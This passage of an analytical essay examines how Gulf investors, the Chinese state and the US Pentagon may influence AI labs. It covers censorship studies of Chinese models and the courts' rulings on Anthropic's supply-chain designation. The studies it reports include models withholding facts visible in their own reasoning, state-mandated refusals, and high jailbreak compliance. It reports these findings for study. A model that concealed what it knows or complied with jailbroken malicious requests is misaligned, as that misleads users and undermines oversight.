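Anthropic's reporting on misuse of its models is one place to look for investor influence. In September 2026, while MGX was a shareholder, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people it had caught using its model Claude for malicious purposes. One case was an influence operation linked to the UAE that targeted the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that the UAE treats as a terrorist organisation.

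Sergie (2026) reports in *Anthropic flags UAE-linked misuse of AI targeting the Muslim Brotherhood* that the operators used about 300 fake social-media accounts and created a front organisation that posed as a non-governmental group. They also ghost-wrote testimony for use at the United Nations and compiled files on European lawmakers, journalists and UN officials.

A link to the UAE does not prove that its government ordered the operation, let alone that MGX's chairman knew of it. Such links vary widely in Anthropic's report, which ties three Iranian operations to named state institutions but reports no evidence that any government directed a network promoting the Congolese government's positions.

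Publishing the Emirati case was bound to be awkward for MGX. If the fund could veto what Anthropic said about the Emirates, or if Anthropic's managers were afraid to offend it at all, the company would probably have kept the case private. Publication is therefore some evidence against the strongest fears about Gulf shareholders.

The strength of this evidence depends on how likely Anthropic would have been to publish the case under investor pressure. Suppose a lab free of investor influence would publish such a case 90% of the time, and a lab under moderate influence would publish it 50% of the time. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely before seeing the case in print should then put the chance that the lab is free of influence at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%. The percentages are invented, but they show why one publication should shift opinion only moderately.

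Anthropic says its report covers the most notable and novel cases it found, not typical ones. Outsiders can't tell whether it left out other Emirati cases, softened the wording of this one or delayed it. Anthropic also risked little by publishing the case, because it had raised $65 billion a few months earlier and was about to sell shares to the public. A harder test would come if MGX wanted something valuable, such as early access to a model, when Anthropic was short of money.

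The operation also shows that people linked to a state can use a lab's model with just an account, without owning any of the lab. Anthropic says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that it banned every account tied to the surveillance operations it uncovered, but that it has seen some of the people behind such projects switch to open-source models. Mali's government ended up running its surveillance platform locally on other models.

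Anthropic could make its next report a better test by counting all the state-linked operations it found, by country, including those it chose not to describe. If it described most of the Russian and Iranian cases but few of the Emirati and Qatari ones, readers would have reason to suspect that its shareholders had influenced the choice.

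## China: how state direction shows in AI models and staff

Outsiders can only guess how much influence a Gulf fund has over Anthropic. In China, the government has published some of its instructions to AI developers, and researchers can check whether developers follow them by asking Chinese models political questions. These tests measure the state's control over a model's answers to the public, but they provide very little evidence about whether an intelligence service can obtain a lab's weights, which depends on other laws.

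### What the intelligence law demands

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 7 doesn't mention theft, but The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece, treats it as an announcement that China would compel its citizens and companies to steal foreign secrets.

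Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University has argued that Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law is "often misunderstood" and that Western fears of party influence on companies are overblown. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019) reports his view and rejects it. People who read the law narrowly can point to the words "in accordance with the law" and to Article 8, which requires intelligence officers to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. In 2018 the telecoms company Huawei gave American regulators a Chinese law firm's opinion that no Chinese law obliged it to plant back doors in its equipment.

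The law sets few limits that a company could invoke, which weakens the narrow reading. WITA's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, first published by the legal site Lawfare, explains that intelligence work can mean gathering information at home or abroad to protect almost any national interest, including economic prosperity. The authorities can detain people who "obstruct" this work, but the law doesn't define obstruction, so a manager can't know whether a polite refusal would count.

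Two less well-known articles of China's intelligence law may matter more to an AI lab. Under Article 14, intelligence agencies may ask organisations and citizens for "necessary support, assistance, and cooperation". Article 16 lets officers enter restricted premises, question people, and read or collect relevant files, according to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*. Because model weights are files, Chinese officers could use a law already in force as a starting point for demanding them, whereas Israel would probably need emergency regulations or a new statute to do so openly. A Chinese company that objected would have little hope of a court overruling the officers.

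How often they do so is unknown. Article 7 would require a lab to keep such a request secret, so the lack of public cases among AI developers is little evidence that these requests are rare.

### The content rules of 2023

In summer 2023 the Chinese government issued interim measures on generative AI that restrict what models may say. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu describe the measures as an extension of the country's older internet censorship. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. Companies that break the rules face penalties under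 China's cybersecurity and data laws.

The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, leaves censoring to the companies and then inspects their work. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers are expected to compile at least 500 questions that their model should refuse, and to make sure it refuses at least 95% of them. To limit excessive caution, the standard also caps refusals at 5% for a second set of questions that the model should answer. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS, a Slovak research institute that studies Asia.

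The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They would not cover a lab that only did research there, though the intelligence law still would.

### Counting refusals

Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in Chinese and English. Four models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five were American (three versions of GPT and two of Llama). Pan and Xu based the questions on events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. In most cases they asked each model each question 100 times.

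BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Some Chinese models also gave false answers instead of refusing. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the American models in that part of the study.

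Most of the models dated from 2023, so the percentages may not describe current models. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max. Its results are a reason to be wary of simple comparisons between countries. One test used 58 political requests and 58 non-political ones of similar harmfulness. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points wider for the political requests, but with only four models from each country, this could easily be chance. Of the 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, about 17 would give a difference at least that large (p = 0.243). The difference disappeared when the two most permissive American models were left out.

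Their other experiment is more convincing because it compares each model with itself. They wrote 216 political requests for help with lawful, peaceful activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. A request might concern Beijing and Shanghai, Washington and Atlanta, or two invented towns. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request was about China, while real foreign cities and invented towns made no meaningful difference. A model that was cautious about politics in general would have refused all three versions at similar rates.

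In the same experiment, the models refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors often left criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models more often changed the subject than refused outright, so counting only refusals would understate the restrictions Chinese speakers face.

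### Deliberate training or biased source text

A Chinese model might avoid a topic because its developer trained it to, or because it learned from text that censors had already cleaned. In the first case the government is steering the company, while in the second the company has inherited the effects of decades of censorship and need not have done anything itself. American models can inherit these effects too. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that state-controlled media appears in training data and can make a model portray Chinese institutions more favourably. Fortune (2026), reporting on similar research, adds that such work does not show Beijing deliberately manipulating American developers.

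Pan and Xu compared languages to try to separate the effect of censored source text from that of regulation. If censored text were the whole cause, the Chinese models should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English, because Chinese censors do not control most English writing. All the models refused more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between countries shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which counts against the idea that Chinese models are simply worse or more timid in general. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the 2023 measures took effect, refused least. That fits the regulation explanation, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain why it refused less.

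Another approach is to look at how a model avoids a question. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model censored, after removing any that one of three other models had flagged as unsafe. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but for 97% of these prompts it skipped that step and gave a stock reply favourable to China. A model that merely lacked information would be more likely to reason its way to a poor answer.

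*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at cases where DeepSeek showed its reasoning and found facts there that were missing from the final answers. The model must have had those facts available, so gaps in the source text can't explain their omission.

None of this proves intent in a particular case. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) concludes that its method cannot distinguish deliberate training from an accidental side effect without access to the training data. Some refusals are also innocent. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, counted answers as refusals even when a model said only that it did not know the person.

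The most direct evidence is the regulator's own report on a 2025 campaign, which Pan and Xu quote. The regulator said that companies including 360 and DeepInsight Technology had made their models more accurate at blocking politically sensitive content, and that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources. If that is accurate, officials influenced both the filters and the source text. The state therefore probably directs much of this censorship, although nobody can say how much of DeepSeek's 36% came from a company decision.

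### The US government's tests

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CAISI reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The underlying rates are less alarming than "four times" suggests. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2–3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. In a later test with more questions, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI warns against comparing these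 scores with those in its DeepSeek report.

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also decides who may buy American chips. When it published the DeepSeek evaluation, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called it a comparison of American and "adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Both facts are reasons for some suspicion about CAISI's choice of tests and headlines. But academics using other methods also found censorship, and CAISI does publish results favourable to Chinese companies, such as its May 2026 finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Neither that evaluation nor CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes results on censorship, so they don't show whether it has increased or decreased in newer models.

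American officials also worry that Chinese models will spread Beijing's views to people who build on them. Naseh and colleagues found that R1's censorship persists when people run the model on their own computers, so it is in the weights. Retraining may remove it, however. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a test in which CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. CTGT compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts and found that the new model had not inherited the censorship. This is one company's study of one pair of models, but it suggests that the Chinese state's influence over a model's answers weakens once other people modify the model.

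### Passports, and a company that moved

The state also has power over the people who build the models. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the US might detain them as bargaining chips. Soon afterwards the technology publication The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither described a general ban on travel. Even so, researchers who need permission to attend a conference have a reason to stay on good terms with whoever grants it.

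Butterfly Effect, an AI developer with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, tried to move the whole company out of China. In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports for its users. That summer it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought it in late December for more than $2 billion.

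Chinese authorities opened an investigation shortly after Meta's purchase of Manus was announced. Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law", but in the spring of 2026 Beijing blocked it on national security grounds and ordered the companies to undo it. The Financial Times reported during the review that China had barred two of the founders from leaving the country. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data and told employees to stop using Manus, and that the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back. On 11 August Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some data created since the sale "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world", but it did not name the requirements.

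The Chinese government had several ways to apply pressure. Manus's founders were Chinese citizens, the company had developed its product in China, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers even though China blocks its social networks. Outsiders can't tell which of these mattered most. The government still had power over Manus after the company had moved its headquarters and shed its Chinese workforce.

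The case also suggests that Beijing has a low threshold for intervening. Manus had no frontier model of its own and built its agent on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. A lab that trained a leading model in China would presumably find it even harder to leave.

### Safety research inside China

The best argument for a safety-focused lab to engage with China despite these risks is that Chinese companies will build advanced models anyway, and release many of them for anyone to download. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, to be probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it appeared in June 2026. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. DeepSeek's most secure model in the 2025 evaluation complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards,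 compared with 8% for the American models. Someone has to persuade these companies to make their models safer, and researchers in Beijing and Shanghai probably have a better chance than Washington officials who call the companies adversaries.

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that describes itself as independent of any government, tracks Chinese safety research and advises developers. In July 2025 it and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework for managing severe AI risks. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of human control over AI, which are the dangers American labs say they worry about most. It also defines "red lines" that a model must not cross, and the laboratory has since tested leading Chinese and foreign models against the framework. The Chinese government evidently tolerates public work on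 these dangers.

Government-linked bodies also run tests. In July 2025 CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It placed one in its "controllable risk" category, three in low risk and nine in medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The other two presumably did worse. But CAICT keeps most of its reported results anonymous, so customers can't use them to avoid the worst model and foreign researchers can't check them.

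Neither Concordia AI nor Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes a list of subjects it must avoid, so outsiders can only infer the limits. A Chinese institute could hardly publish Pan and Xu's study, which treats a refusal to discuss Liu Xiaobo as a fault. Research on how the police use AI against Uyghurs, or on whether the intelligence services have obtained a company's model weights, would be at least as dangerous for its authors. The 2024 standard puts political content at the top of its list of safety risks, ahead of discrimination and privacy, so in official Chinese usage a model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings is safer than one that answers.

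Safety researchers may aid censorship even if they stay away from politics. A method that helps a model resist attempts to extract a pathogen recipe may also help it refuse to answer questions about Tiananmen. Researchers could reduce this problem by working on tests for dangerous abilities, which help censors much less than stronger refusals do.

If foreign labs cut off these groups, they would lose colleagues who can read Chinese developers' technical reports closely, meet the developers' engineers and explain foreign concerns to officials. They would gain little protection for their own model weights, since joint research on testing methods doesn't require sharing a model. The travel advice already makes such contact harder, because Chinese researchers who can't safely visit California must rely on colleagues there to travel to Shanghai.

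## The United States: the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, and whether a lab could leave

When the Pentagon tried to change Anthropic's terms of use, the dispute went to two American courts, and the government filed its internal memos and emails on a public docket. Outsiders therefore know more about this dispute than about any other state attempt to pressure a safety-focused lab. China's intelligence law, by contrast, requires a lab to keep secret demands confidential.

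### From a $200 million contract to a ban

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts a mostly undisputed history. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, and a Pentagon security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

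Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave other customers. For example, the Pentagon could use Claude to conduct offensive cyber operations and analyse foreign intelligence. But the terms always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons would choose and attack targets without a human decision.

That autumn the Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On surveillance, it argued that existing law did not address what AI makes possible, so a programme could be legal and still monitor Americans far more closely than before. On weapons, it said Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake would do. A better model might remove the objection to weapons but not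 the one to surveillance. Dario Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, saw the bans as a private company's veto over military decisions. On 9 January 2026 he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI services contract. At a meeting on 24 February he told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first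 implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and NASA began cutting off Claude within days. Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest contract draft.

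### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts. Section 3252, which dates from 2010, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from the military's national security systems if an "adversary" might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader. According to the National Law Review, it covers the risk that "any person" might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" information technology that the government buys.

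| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Court and date | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
| Free-speech claim | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |
| Claim to a hearing beforehand | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |
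| Designation | Struck down | Upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, read Section 3252 as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code. She could not see how it applied to a supplier that stated its terms openly. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, although its own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael warned of back doors and said Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. The government later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

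Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance". Lin held separately that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before penalising it. Any of her three grounds would have been enough alone, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). She replaced a temporary injunction from March with a permanent one, but rejected a claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers.

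Four weeks later the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design by training it not to perform certain tasks. He held that "manipulate" does not imply bad intent, so Anthropic's motives did not matter. His main concern, as quoted by MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, was that a critical defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage" because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training".

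The wording of the laws explains much of the difference between the rulings, but the judges also stressed different facts. Lin found that the two bans were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The refusals the government complained about occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit looked more at what Anthropic could do next. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it.

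Every AI developer can do the same. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her description would fit any competitor's model too. Anthropic stood out because it had announced limits and would not give up all of them.

On free speech, the judges drew opposite conclusions from largely the same events. The D.C. Circuit saw no causal connection between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion, because the Pentagon had tolerated the advocacy for years and acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this view, since he tied it to that term and delivered it two days before Amodei's public refusal. But Michael complained about the press in a memo on security risks, which is hard to explain if only the contract mattered. Anthropic's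 speech and its refusal of the term probably both played a part.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. Under the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor that openly enforces a lawful restriction must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. The judges did not divide neatly by party, since Trump appointed both judges in the majority and President Biden appointed Lin, but the first President Bush appointed Henderson.

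The Pentagon's supporters object to the restrictions even if Anthropic meant well. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief for the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a vital product. His argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it could do. It may also justify keeping Claude out of weapons that contractors build for the military, but it doesn't justify ordering those contractors to end all business with Anthropic.

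On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, if necessary with all its judges. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's complaint that the panel had "transformed a statute aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers nearly every contractor. Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no question of broad significance. Full-court rehearings are rare, but Samuel Morse, writing two days later in Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks this one is likely, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then.

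### When a safety restriction counts as a defect

Labs usually present a model's refusal of dangerous requests as a safety feature. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon can treat the training behind those refusals as a supply-chain risk, even if the lab discloses it and means well.

The same reasoning could apply to many other suppliers. The National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay, and could therefore "deny" the government access. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask about a logistics contractor that won't send staff to a war zone without enough protection. Both cases are hypothetical, and a future court might find ways to exclude them. Until then, such companies depend largely on the restraint of whoever is defence secretary.

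A lab could try to avoid ending up in Anthropic's position by keeping its limits in the contract and not training them into the version it sells to the government. According to Lin, Anthropic had largely done this with the two bans. The majority still worried that Anthropic might enforce its terms through training, and a lab can't easily prove that it won't do so in its next model.

More testing could help. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers already test each new Claude model before the military uses it, and Lin found nothing in the government's file explaining why those tests would miss hidden problems. The D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's preference for a "clean break" over a slow and expensive review of each system. That preference is understandable in a war, but it gives a lab little chance to show that its restrictions are harmless in a particular use.

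A lab could also accept "all lawful uses" and offer its objections as advice. It would keep the Pentagon as a customer, but the only limits on surveillance would be those set by the law at the time, and Anthropic had refused because it thought the law was out of date. Or the lab could turn down all military work, but a defence contractor might still build the lab's model into a product for the Pentagon and revive the dispute.

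The ruling also gives labs a reason to say less about their models' limits. A lab that publishes exactly what its model will refuse gives the government evidence to use against it, while a less open competitor may have trained in similar refusals without the Pentagon noticing. Outsiders rely on such disclosures to judge a model's safety.

### What the courts protected

The permanent injunction still blocks the Section 3252 designation and related action by other agencies, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin also found Hegseth's order to military contractors unlawful, and the government conceded in court that no statute authorised it. That order was probably the greatest danger to Anthropic. Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing power and also sell services to the Pentagon, so the order, read literally,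 would have forced them to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

The lawsuits also made officials explain themselves. They had to produce Michael's memo, and they dropped the claim about back doors when Anthropic contested it with evidence. The public learned that the government had kept negotiating with a company it called an unacceptable risk, and that by April it was discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's next model.

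But no court ordered the Pentagon to keep buying Claude, and Lin said it was free to choose its supplier. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. According to Mondaq, the court also excused the Pentagon's failure to follow the 2018 act's procedures before the designation, because the error was harmless. The next lab to be excluded may therefore learn of the exclusion only after it has taken effect.

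The courts could not prevent all the early damage. Lin's first injunction came 27 days after Trump's order. By then a partner company had replaced Claude with a competitor's model in work for the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

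Anthropic estimates its losses in the billions of dollars, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The D.C. Circuit was sceptical and noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

Anthropic could also afford to fight in two courts at once, and it had support that few companies would get. Employees of OpenAI and Google, former military leaders and 149 former judges were among those who filed briefs supporting it. A lab with fifty employees and one large government customer might well have signed instead.

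### Quieter ways to steer a lab

Writers on soft nationalization expect governments to gain influence over labs mainly through ordinary dealings, such as contracts, security clearances, reporting requirements and the supply of chips.

The contract gave the Pentagon little financial influence over Anthropic. It was worth at most $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic could also lose its much larger business with other agencies, contractors and their suppliers, which might drop a company that the Pentagon had called a risk. A contract of the same size could be enough on its own to give the Pentagon influence over a small lab.

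A lab needs a security clearance to do classified work. Clearances take a long time to get, and the government can suspend them quickly. The process also gives officials a say in who owns the company, since a firm with significant foreign shareholders may have to limit their influence before it can hold a clearance. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1988, American courts have been very reluctant to second-guess decisions about individual clearances, so a lab whose engineers lost theirs would be less likely to win a judgment like Lin's.

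Reporting duties look the mildest, and safety-focused labs often support them. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training plans, safety tests and protection of model weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such reports help officials spot a dangerous model early, but officials can also learn from them which lab has something the government might want to ask for.

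An American lab doesn't need a licence to buy chips at home. But the Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of a private customer's, and a lab that wants to build abroad depends on export rules that Washington can rewrite. Hegseth also threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply an unrestricted Claude. That would have been much closer to co-option than the designation, which pushed Claude out of military systems. Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows the government to change a company's terms or make it retrain a model. Hegseth never invoked it against Anthropic, so the courts did not have to decide.

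Judges can do little about informal influence. Before the dispute became public, Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use, perhaps because it thought them unnecessary or because it wanted to keep the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon got most of what it wanted through ordinary negotiation, without issuing an order that anyone could challenge.

### Could a lab leave?

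A large American lab that wanted to leave the country would be more like Yandex in Russia than Google in China, because most of what it depends on is in the United States.

Computing capacity is the biggest obstacle to a move. Anthropic announced a deal in October 2025 for access to up to a million of Google's AI chips. Europe has about 57,000 chips, according to Leicht, who wants allied democracies to host more of the American labs' work. It would need more than 17 times as many to match the full deal. Chip counts are a rough measure, because some chips are several times as powerful as others and both figures will change as companies build. But better figures would have to be very different to make a quick move possible. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days, while large data centres take years to build and connect to the power grid.

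The American government could also slow construction. It controls exports of advanced chips and claims authority over many made abroad with American technology. It has generally let companies in Western Europe buy them without individual licences, so a lab might start its move without difficulty. If Washington decided to stop the move, the Commerce Department could tighten the rules or put the lab on the Entity List, as it did with NSO Group. Europe has no supplier that could replace Nvidia or Google at this scale.

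A president could also try to block the legal side of the move. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat can prohibit transactions in which foreigners have an interest. This power might cover the transfer of Anthropic's assets to a new European company. If an existing foreign company tried to buy the lab instead, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States could review the purchase and the president could forbid it.

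The 1977 act covers only threats that come at least largely from abroad, which would be awkward to argue about a San Francisco company that wanted to get away from its own government. The act also exempts most exports of information, and a lab could argue that model weights are information. But a court might take months to rule, and the D.C. Circuit's refusal to suspend the Pentagon's designation suggests that the ban might stay in force in the meantime.

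Raising capital would be a smaller problem, because foreign companies can also sell shares in New York. But open conflict with Washington would still frighten some investors, and Anthropic has to pay for its $895 billion of purchases and leases. Moving its legal home abroad would not release it from those contracts. It might not even change its tax status, since American law generally still treats a company as American if its old shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent.

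If it moved, the lab could also lose the legal rights that helped it in California. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that Section 3252 omits the usual hearing before a penalty, presumably because most hostile suppliers are foreign and have no constitutional right to one. Lin ruled for Anthropic on this point partly because it was a domestic company. A lab that had moved to Paris and kept only customers in the United States would have a weaker claim, although the French government might defend it through diplomacy.

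One gap in these barriers is that the weights themselves may not be subject to any specific export control. The abandoned diffusion rule would have required licences for sending the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. After its repeal, a lab could probably have copied its weights to a server in Ireland without a licence. The Commerce Department could quickly close this gap for a single company by notifying it that a particular export needs a licence, without first writing a general rule. A lab that waited until a dispute began might therefore be too late to move its weights.

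A lab that left might not need to move its computers either. Foreign companies routinely rent machines in American data centres, so a lab could put its headquarters and staff in London and keep training its models in Texas. This would avoid the problem of Europe's 57,000 chips, but an American court or a nervous cloud provider could still cut the lab off from its machines and the working copy of its weights. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those training large models, which would help officials identify which labs to cut off.

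The American government also has reasons to let a lab leave quietly, or to settle its dispute with it. A public fight would disrupt agencies and businesses that use the lab's models, and might persuade other labs to open their next offices abroad. China blocked the sale of Manus after the company had moved to Singapore, but there is no public sign that the American government has tried to stop an AI lab from moving abroad. No leading American lab has tried to leave, so nobody knows how hard the government would try to stop one.

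A gradual move is more realistic. Before any dispute, a lab could open research offices in allied countries, rent computers there and keep encrypted backups of its weights outside the United States. After several years, it might be able to carry on at a smaller scale if its home government turned against it. But each new site would give another state leverage over the lab, and the transfers could attract the attention the lab hoped to avoid.

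Researchers can leave the United States far more easily than their employer can. The government does not normally stop engineers from resigning and moving abroad, though export rules can restrict what technical information they share. If Anthropic's managers had accepted the Pentagon's terms, staff who objected could have started another lab in London or Paris, but they would have had to leave Claude's weights behind and find new investors and chips.

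## What a contested location costs in reputation

Anthropic lost government work because of the Pentagon's ban but became more popular. Fortune (2026) reported that within days Anthropic's app was the most downloaded in the Apple and Android stores, and that the company had counted a record number of new users that Monday. Its investors disagreed about the dispute. One of them, Patrick Hable, expected a "net positive", with "Contracts lost but millions of supporters won". Officials, users and shareholders reacted differently to the same refusal, so the effect on a lab's reputation depends on the audience.

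### Five audiences

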